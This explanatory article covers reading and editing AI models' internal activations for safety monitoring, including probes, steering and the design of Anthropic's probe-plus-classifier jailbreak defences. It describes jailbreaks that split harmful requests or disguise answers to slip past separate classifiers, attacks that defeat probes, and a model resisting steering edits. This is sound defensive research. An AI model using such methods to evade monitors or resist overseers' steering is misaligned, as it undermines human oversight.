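# Where to read or edit the internal states of an AI system for oversight

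## What are the sites, and how are they read and edited?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Each step produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which anyone with access to the running system can record or change. A developer, an auditor or monitoring software can therefore look for signs of danger before any output appears, and can try to correct the computation while it runs. Interest in this approach comes partly from doubts about relying on a model's written reasoning, which does not always match its internal reasoning, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

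A site is a place in the computation, specified by a component (a separately built or trained part of the system), a layer within it and, usually, a position in the input. There are four kinds. A conditioning input is the encoded prompt, image or other signal that one component passes to another to direct its output. Intermediate layers are the steps between a network's input and output. A bottleneck is a narrow stage between input and output, and it is strict only if no path goes around it. The output head is the last part of a model and turns the final internal state into words, pixels or actions.

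Reading a site means computing something from its activation without changing it. Editing a site means changing its activation, so that all later computations that depend on it use the new values. Developers can also edit more permanently by altering the weights (the fixed numbers that a network learned in training) that produce the activation.

### One request in three systems

Suppose a user asks a chat model "How do I sharpen a knife?", asks an image generator for "a knife on a table", and tells a robot to "pick up the knife".

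The chat model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In the largest GPT-2, the early language model that the blog post *interpreting GPT* dissects, the vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens and each becomes a list of 1,600 numbers. The list at each position then passes through 48 layers. A layer does not replace the list but adds to it:

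list after the layer = list before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately) transforms what is already there. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it at any layer into the contributions of earlier parts. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the transformer especially open to such analysis.

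After the last layer, the output head, a single matrix, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each position can take in information only from itself and the positions before it, so only the last position has access to the whole request. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore offers 1,600 combinations of layer and position at which to read or edit. The viewer *MicroLens* (2026) shows the stream as a grid in which each cell is one layer at one position.

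In a text-only chat model, the prompt serves as the conditioning input. The residual stream keeps the same width throughout, so there is no narrow stage between the layers. The closest thing to a bottleneck is the text the model generates, because the last layer's output at one step can reach the first layer at the next step only as a chosen token. This bottleneck is not strict, because attention carries results from the lower and middle layers of earlier positions directly to later ones.

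*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides an image generator such as Stable Diffusion into three networks that run in sequence: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder, whose decoder produces the picture. The text encoder turns a prompt such as "a knife on a table" into a series of vectors. The system fills a small grid, called the latent, with random noise. The denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, the system removes some of it, and these two steps repeat until the latent is clean. The decoder then expands the latent into pixels. Using a latent saves computation because it is smaller than the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the design, shrinks each side by a fixed factor. At a factor of 8, a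 picture 512 pixels wide needs a latent 64 cells wide.

The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image supplies a query Q, and each vector of the text encoding supplies a key K and a value V. The network computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a query, so each location takes in mostly the values of text vectors whose keys match its query. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the text enters this way at several levels of resolution. Kim and Qi also describe classifier-free guidance, in which the system estimates the noise at every step both with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference.

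The denoising network in these systems is a U-Net, which shrinks its internal maps stage by stage and then enlarges them again. In the face generator behind *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), which works on pixels directly, the input has 3 × 256 × 256 numbers and the deepest map has 512 × 8 × 8, a sixth as many. Researchers call the space of activations at this deepest point h-space. Skip connections copy maps from the shrinking half straight to the enlarging half. *CASL* (2026) gives as a reason to edit in h-space that these connections do not directly influence that layer. They do carry a good deal of information around it, so h-space is not a strict bottleneck, unlike the finished latent, which is all the decoder receives.

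The robot model joins a vision-language backbone to an action expert. The backbone is a transformer much like the chat model, except that it takes in camera images as well as the instruction. The action expert starts from noise, as the image generator does, and refines it into a sequence of movements. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes three current robot models with one formula, here slightly simplified:

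a = A(s, C₁, C₂, …; ε)

The actions a depend on the robot's bodily state s (where the design feeds it in directly), random noise ε, and signals C₁, C₂ and so on from the backbone, one for each block of the action expert. MolmoBot, one of the three designs, has 36 such connections. The action expert thus receives the backbone's results from every stage of processing, and the same activations serve as the backbone's intermediate layers and as conditioning input to the action expert. Camera images and words can influence the movement only through these connections, though the designers did not make the combined channel narrow.

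| Kind of site | Chat model | Image generator | Robot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning input | Prompt tokens | Text encoding | Backbone signals to the action expert |
| Intermediate layers | Residual stream at each layer and position | Stages of the U-Net at each denoising step | Layers of the backbone and of the action expert |
| Bottleneck | Text written so far (not strict) | h-space (not strict); finished latent (strict) | All backbone connections together (strict for images and words, but wide) |
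| Output head | Matrix that scores the next token | Image decoder | Last stage of the action expert |

### Fitting a direction, scoring with it and steering

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three harmful requests produce the activations (3, 4), (5, 4) and (4, 1) at some layer, and three harmless ones produce (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2). The harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the difference-of-means direction, v = (3, 2).

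A new activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in v. For (3, 2) this gives 3×3 + 2×2 = 13. The harmful average scores 18 and the harmless average 5, so a threshold halfway between them, at 11.5, would flag the new request. A small classifier like this is called a probe. If a probe can predict a property from a site, the property is decodable there, whether or not the model uses it.

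The same direction can also be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs. Adding v to the harmless activation (2, 0), which scores 6, moves it to (5, 2), which scores 19. Adding v to the harmless average gives the harmful average, and Bajwa and Poesio scale their steering directions so that a strength of +1 always makes this shift. An overseer will more often want to subtract v. For example, subtracting half of v from the suspicious activation (3, 2) leaves (1.5, 1), which scores 6.5. The score must fall because the edit is along the direction the probe measures. Whether the model's answer also changes depends on the later layers, so the overseer can only find out by checking the answer.

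Logistic regression is the other common way to fit a probe. It fits weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for harmful activations h and close to 0 for harmless ones. While the difference of means weights each number by the gap between the two averages, logistic regression weights it by how much it helps to tell individual cases apart, and so may give less weight to a number that varies widely within each class. Its weights also form a direction that can be used for steering. A text has one activation per token, so both methods need a rule for turning these into a single score. Bajwa and Poesio compare taking the last token, averaging over tokens and learning which tokens to weight. Barez and colleagues advise against using more elaborate probes without special reason, since a powerful enough probe can compute the property from unrelated features.

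The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 18 and 9, and three harmless ones score 12, 6 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 9 against 12), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe would have an AUROC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm also needs a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 8 would catch both harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of one in three, while a threshold of 15 would raise no false alarms but miss one harmful request.

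### Looking through the output head, and swapping activations

The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT* (2020), reads an intermediate layer without labelled examples. It applies the output head to the residual stream at that layer, as if the model stopped there, and ranks the tokens the model would produce. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes explicit that this works only if the layer already stores a concept in the format the output head expects. Early layers often store concepts in a different format, and two later versions try to correct for this. The tuned lens learns a translation from each layer to the last, and the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at the layer would, on average, alter the final state.

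Probes and the logit lens can show that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one, and check whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this site by site maps where the landmark matters. The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and ask for a place, so sites that handle the language or the type of question will not show up.

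The direction of the swap also matters. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the site is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give different results. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone, disabling one changes nothing, so a necessity test will wrongly suggest that neither matters. A sufficiency test will miss parts that only produce the behaviour together, because copying one of them is not enough to restore it.

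### Three tests for a site

An overseer can put any site to three tests: causal relevance, robustness and auditability.

A site is causally relevant if its activation makes a difference to the behaviour. Barez and colleagues measure this partly by necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers replace the activation with a neutral reference value. If a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests, and only 20 after the replacement, the necessity score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Sufficiency is how much of the behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the site. Barez and colleagues also ask for specificity, which compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effect on other behaviours. An edit that stops threats involving a knife but also spoils advice on sharpening knives would score poorly on specificity.

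A reading or an edit is robust if it still works under new conditions. One that works on the examples used to develop it may fail when the wording, topic or language changes, when the developer updates the model, or when someone tries to defeat it.

Auditability depends on whether an outsider can check a claim about the model. Anyone with access to the logs can read the prompts and answers. To check a probe at layer 20, an outsider needs the probe, the data behind it, and either the model's weights or a record of its activations. They must also establish what the probe's score represents. Barez and colleagues suggest a practical check on such explanations, in which people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, to measure how much more often they are right with it.

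Each test needs separate answers for reading and for editing. A probe succeeds if the activation correlates with the property for any reason, but an edit succeeds only if later parts of the system use what it changes. In the six activations from the worked example, the first number separates harmful from harmless perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while the second has an AUROC of only 0.83 (counting a tie as half). If the later layers respond only to the second number, the first is still the best place to read, but editing it does nothing. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that the best layer to read can likewise differ from the best layer to edit. Errors also have different consequences, since a bad reading leads to a missed case or a needless alarm but leaves the model's answer unchanged, while a bad edit can damage answers that had nothing wrong with them.

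## What limits a reading or an edit at a single site?

Anyone reading an activation can recover only information that went into it, and an edit can change only the parts of the computation that depend on that activation. Both limits come from the structure of the network, so a better probe or steering direction cannot remove them.

### The information ceiling

Let O be everything the model receives, A the activation at some site, and Y the property an overseer wants to predict, such as whether a request is dangerous. In a trained model with fixed weights, the same input always produces the same activation, so A = f(O) for some function f. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a paper mainly about when a probe may trigger an alarm, states what follows:

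I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much learning A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has O. It equals H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A), where H is uncertainty in bits. Anyone who has O can run the model to obtain A, so H(Y | O, A) equals H(Y | O) and the difference is zero. The same reasoning covers decisions. If a probe raises alarms by some rule h(A), an overseer with unlimited computing power could raise the same alarms by computing h(f(O)) from the input.

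Processing can lose information about an input but cannot add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied this principle, the data-processing inequality, to probes. Language models lose almost nothing about their prompts. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, different prompts produce different final states at the last position with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Exceptions are possible if the developer rounds the numbers coarsely or gives two tokens identical starting vectors. The prompt and the hidden state therefore contain nearly the same information, so the amount of information gives no reason to prefer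 one site to another.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows the limit in practice. It tests methods that use a language model to describe an activation in words. On datasets where the task was to extract features of the input, a language model given only the input text did at least as well as these methods.

### Usable information

Real monitors have limited computing power and data, so some sites can be much more useful to them than others. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted coded messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decipher them, but they are useless to a reader who can't decipher them. Deciphering adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it makes the plans available.

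To capture this, Xu and colleagues fix a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average value of −log₂ f(y | x) that any predictor f in V achieves, where f(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

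If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase it.

For example, suppose a user asks a home assistant to switch a device on (a = 1) or off (a = 0), and the device is either a smoke alarm (b = 1) or a gas burner (b = 0). Switching the burner on or the alarm off is dangerous, so the danger y is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1.

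| Request | a | b | ab | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burner on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on (a, b) computes w₁a + w₂b + c and flags the request if the result is positive. Classifying the two safe requests correctly requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. Classifying the two dangerous ones correctly requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. These two sums contradict each other, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right. The score a + b − 0.5 gets three right but wrongly flags the request to switch the smoke alarm on.

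If the four requests are equally common, (a, b) contains one bit of information about the danger, but logistic regression can use none of it. It predicts best by assigning every request a probability of 50%, because any other weights worsen the predictions for some requests by more than they improve them for others.

Suppose a hidden layer also holds the product ab. The danger equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe gets all four cases right and the usable information rises from zero to one bit. The layer adds no information beyond a and b, but it computes their product, which the probe could not.

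Finally, suppose the model's output keeps only a, as in the reply "Switching it on." Half of the requests to switch something on are dangerous, and so are half of the requests to switch something off, so no monitor can do better than chance from this output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loss. It divides the information about the correct answer in the model's output by the information about it in the hidden state, and uses a low ratio to identify errors in which the hidden state encodes the answer but the output does not reflect it.

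A linear probe can score poorly either because the information is gone or because it is in a form the probe can't easily use. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the input or output. They train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the layer together, then take the difference in performance.

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, applied this test to models that turn a sentence into human movement. Like image generators, these models start from noise, and at each step they estimate the finished motion. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on the best layer of one model predicted how balanced the final motion would be with an R² of 0.84 (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains), while a linear probe on the model's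 own estimate reached 0.72. The layer scored higher because it was easier for a linear probe to read, not because it held information missing from the estimate. When Ghorbani tuned more flexible probes equally carefully for both, the estimate scored 0.889, the layer 0.863, and the two together 0.889.

The one clear exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall, for which the layers of this model added about 0.08 to R² early on, and the gain faded as the estimate caught up. Ghorbani also revisited a video model in which a linear probe on the compressed video could not distinguish physically plausible clips from implausible ones. After one fixed nonlinear step, which measured the size of local changes between frames, a linear probe identified the plausible clip in 78% of pairs. This step plays the same role as the product ab in the XOR example.

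### Limited data and computing power

V-information describes the best predictor in V, but a monitor's developer has to find that predictor from examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows as V becomes richer. A simple probe on a layer that has already done the hard computation may therefore need fewer examples than a text model that must learn that computation. Hewitt and colleagues note that V-information does not measure this reduction in examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information for an observer who has learned from a particular dataset, and under this definition, too, processing can add information.

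Examples of real misbehaviour may be very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. The benefit was small and mixed for spam in text messages rather than emails. Spam is a simple concept for a language model, so the result is weak evidence about subtle or novel misbehaviour.

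The savings in computation are clearer. A probe can reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes matched or beat small language models used as monitors, with orders of magnitude less computation. Anthropic built a monitor that reused its model's own layers and added one layer's worth of computation. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic recommends testing such monitors against attackers who adapt to them before relying on these figures.

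### When an activation can tell an observer more

The ceiling applies only to an observer who has all of O. Someone who monitors a user's messages may not see the developer's hidden instructions or a document the model retrieved. The activations also depend on these, so a probe can pick up information missing from the visible text. Gao asks anyone who compares a probe with a text monitor to state what the monitor's text leaves out.

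The proof also assumes the observer knows the weights. An outsider who cannot run the model cannot compute A from O, and so may learn from an activation how this particular model handles the request. This matters if Y is the model's own future behaviour.

Random sampling is another exception. A chat model draws each token from a set of probabilities, so the prompt alone does not determine the activations at later positions. The ceiling holds again if O includes the text written so far. Ghorbani likewise has to count the random noise as an input for motion generators. But no activation can reveal the result of a future draw. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in a hundred tries, its state before the first token can at best show the 1% risk, while the finished text shows whether the answer was harmful.

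### What an edit misses

For an edit, the question is which later computations depend on the site. Suppose a model's score for giving a harmful answer is

output = 3u + 2v

and an overseer can edit only u. For a dangerous request u = v = 1, so the output is 5. For a harmless one both are 0, and so is the output. Setting u to 0 lowers the dangerous score from 5 to 2. The remaining 2 arrives through v, which the edit does not touch. The overseer could push harder and set u to −2/3, which brings the dangerous score to exactly 0. But the same edit moves the harmless score from 0 to −2. To cancel v without this side effect, the overseer would have to know v in each case.

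Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a similar split in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they would have had for the opposite statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect, and the rest reached the output by other routes.

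So far v has been independent of u. If the model computes v from u, an edit to u changes both. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an edit's direct effect, with everything else held fixed, from its total effect, in which all later parts recompute. In the example, the direct effect of u is 3 per unit. The total effect is 5 per unit if v = u and 1 per unit if v = −u.

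Later layers can offset much of the effect of an edit at a single site. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of single attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. When they replaced a middle layer, where the response was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred token. They called this compensation self-repair.

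Ahmad and colleagues propose that much of this apparent compensation is instead like the case v = −u, in which a later part opposes u all the time. When an edit removes u, the opposition goes too, so the output falls by less than the direct effect would suggest, although nothing has responded to the damage. They tested this by changing the key neurons in graded steps. A backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise, whereas steady opposition should change in proportion to the edit. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the edit could reach, 68 had a reliable proportional response, and 52 of these opposed the key neurons. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On either account, an overseer cannot tell from a site's direct contribution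 how much an edit there will achieve.

Text that a model writes after an edit can also counteract it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were steered towards irrelevant topics, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Such explicit recoveries occurred in 3.8% of cases. This tendency could protect a model from an attacker's steering, but it could also make an overseer's steering fail.

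### Which sites are strict bottlenecks?

In the example, u and v together form a strict bottleneck, and setting both determines the output. But u alone is not a strict bottleneck, because v provides a way around it.

Information can bypass a single token position in the middle of a transformer. Suppose a model with 32 layers is asked "How do I sharpen a knife?" and an overseer edits the residual stream at "knife" after layer 20. Attention in the first 20 layers may already have copied information about the knife to the last position, which produces the answer. If the overseer edits the last position instead, attention at layer 21 can copy the information from "knife" again.

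In a plain decoder-only transformer (one that processes the prompt and its own output as a single sequence), the residual stream across all positions at any one layer determines the probabilities of the next token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this one layer at a time. Layer 21, for example, computes its queries, keys and values, and with them its attention and MLP updates, using only the stream after layer 20, fixed weights and token positions. The stream after layer 20 therefore determines the stream after layer 21. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the stream after layer 20 also determines the probabilities of the next token.

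Qasim and colleagues checked this with two small models. They ran one prompt about the capital of Australia and another about the language of France, then replaced the second run's whole stream at one layer with the first run's. Whichever layer they chose, the resulting probabilities were identical to those of the Australian prompt, and the answer was "Canberra". But a strict site can still be large. With 50 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, it contains 204,800 numbers, and the proof does not show which of them to change. The proof also does not extend to image generators in which cross-attention delivers the prompt at many layers, because the prompt can re-enter above the edited layer.

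While generating text, a chat model saves time by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer in the KV cache. If an overseer edits only the newest token after layer 20, the earlier tokens' stored entries for layers 21 to 32 stay unchanged, and information can bypass the edit through them. To prevent this, the overseer must also edit the earlier positions and recompute their keys and values in the later layers. Qasim and colleagues show that the residual stream contains the information needed to recompute them. In six models, the keys and values they recomputed from it matched the stored ones exactly, except for keys in layers with sliding-window attention, which also depend on a token's place within the window.

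Even this edit is strict only for the next token, because the token after that starts again at the first layer and can draw on keys and values stored below the edit. The overseer therefore has to repeat the edit at each new position. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) instead changes the stored keys and values themselves, at a chosen position in every layer. It does this once, after the model has processed the prompt, and all later tokens then attend to the altered entries.

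Reading and editing have different limits at the last position of a prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues found that no two of the prompts they compared produced the same state there at any layer they examined, so a powerful enough reader could in principle recover the entire prompt from this one position. But after an edit there at a middle layer, later layers can still draw the original information from the other positions.

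## Should a language-model monitor read the prompt, the hidden layers or the output?

A monitor that reads only the prompt can stop a dangerous request before the model answers, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. Reading only the output avoids that problem, but the answer may be impossible to interpret without the prompt. The hidden layers reflect both the prompt and the answer so far, and a probe can read them with almost no extra computation. Anthropic has tested monitors at all three sites against paid attackers, and the system it described in January 2026 combines a probe with a classifier that reads the text of the whole exchange.

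### From two text filters to one

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that other models write from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

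*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model then put together. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not recognise it without the prompt. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another lowered it only to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability even less.

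Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt still in its context. This needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier worked well when given both the prompt and the answer. It needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger classifier now read the answers.

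To compare the systems, Anthropic paid red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to look for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight, and it took 100 hours.

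### Putting a probe first

To lower the cost, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a cascade, in which a cheap first stage reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it never refuses anything itself. In the earlier of their two cascades, both stages were text classifiers, and the first passed on about 10% of traffic. This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A threefold saving came from using a newer and better optimised second-stage model, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the cascade design.

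The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model. (Google, too, has deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.) Anthropic's probe reads every layer. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and its score also counts towards the verdict on those exchanges:

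final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

| System | Model it guarded | Computation (old pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
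| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The final system clearly saves a large amount of computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. However, its refusal rate is higher than those of the two systems before it. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction in the refusal rate, but this is relative to the original classifiers' rate of 0.38%, not that of the newer version in the table.

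The figures for vulnerabilities are harder to interpret. The four systems guarded three different models, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria, and increased the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the figures may understate the improvement.

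The counts are also very small, and the last rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old pair, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (assuming they occur independently). At the text-only cascade's rate, they would produce 1.7 on average, so the red-teaming gives almost no evidence that the probe made the cascade more robust. It does suggest that the cascade could use an eighth of the compute without becoming much less robust.

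In the paid programme, no attack on either cascade got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the text-only cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How the probe learns from labels on whole exchanges

Each training label marks an entire exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to produce a score after every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through. Ordinary training counts every token equally. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, this training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph.

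Cunningham, Wei and colleagues make two changes. The first is to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. If one stray token scores 20 and the fifteen around it score −2, the average is about −0.6, which is still on the harmless side of zero. The second change is to weight the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by the smoothed score z at each position t:

weight at t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions)

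The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −3 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, and the weighted loss is 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be 2.37, nearly all of it a penalty for low scores on the opening, which is harmless. If a harmless exchange produced the same three scores, the 3 would be a false alarm with almost all the weight, and the loss would be 3.04. The heavy penalty makes sense because one alarm is enough to stop an answer once the system is running.

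Each change reduced the attack success rate in tests on past jailbreaks, and the two together reduced it most. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

### Do probes and text classifiers make different mistakes?

These tests used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every monitor set to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary chats. They isolate the effect of the probe better than the live red-teaming does, because all the monitors were run on the same exchanges. The probe alone almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a text classifier about a third the size. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

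The likely reason is that the probe and the text classifier fail on different exchanges. Their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two text classifiers. However, the two text classifiers had similar training, so two less similar ones might also complement each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the test exchanges, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

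*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a similar pattern outside Anthropic. Its probes detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. They read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and were trained only on synthetic conversations. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on six other datasets, most of them natural text. Combining a probe with a small text monitor improved the results even when the text monitor alone performed worse than the probe.

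This study's cascade instead sent the text monitor the cases closest to the probe's median score, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two scores. With one fine-tuned text monitor of 8 billion parameters, checking the most uncertain 40% of cases worked as well as running that monitor on everything. The combination came close to matching the strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with much less computation.

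The best probe was weaker at strict thresholds than its mean AUROC suggests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best text monitor caught 55%. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Placing a harmful request after a harmless one lowered the probe's score. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it considerably, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted monitor. The text monitors did not receive these extra examples, so the comparison favours the probe.

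Researchers still disagree about whether probes are harder to fool. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations, but *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* cites attacks that defeat linear probes, often by attackers with access to the model's weights. The red-teamers in Anthropic's programme could only send prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how well probes resist an attacker who can compute the activations.

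### A linear probe or a retrained final layer

A linear probe takes less compute than other ways of reusing a model's computation, but it is not the most powerful. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with retraining a copy of the model's final layer. Only the copy is retrained, so the earlier layers and the answers the user receives do not change. The monitor ends the prompt with a question about whether the dialogue contains information that enables biological harm, and the retrained layer completes the reply with "harmful" or "not".

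Both kinds of monitor read only the prompt. As noted earlier, the retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier with about 25% of the main model's running cost. The best linear probes performed between classifiers with 2% and 9% of that cost. The true added costs are confidential, but in illustrative figures the retrained layer adds 4.25% to the cost of running the model and the probe adds 0.1%.

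A linear probe did about equally well with and without the added question, so the question alone cannot explain the retrained layer's advantage. Unlike a linear probe, a full layer can combine information from different tokens and compute nonlinear features, as in the XOR example. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear further improvement.

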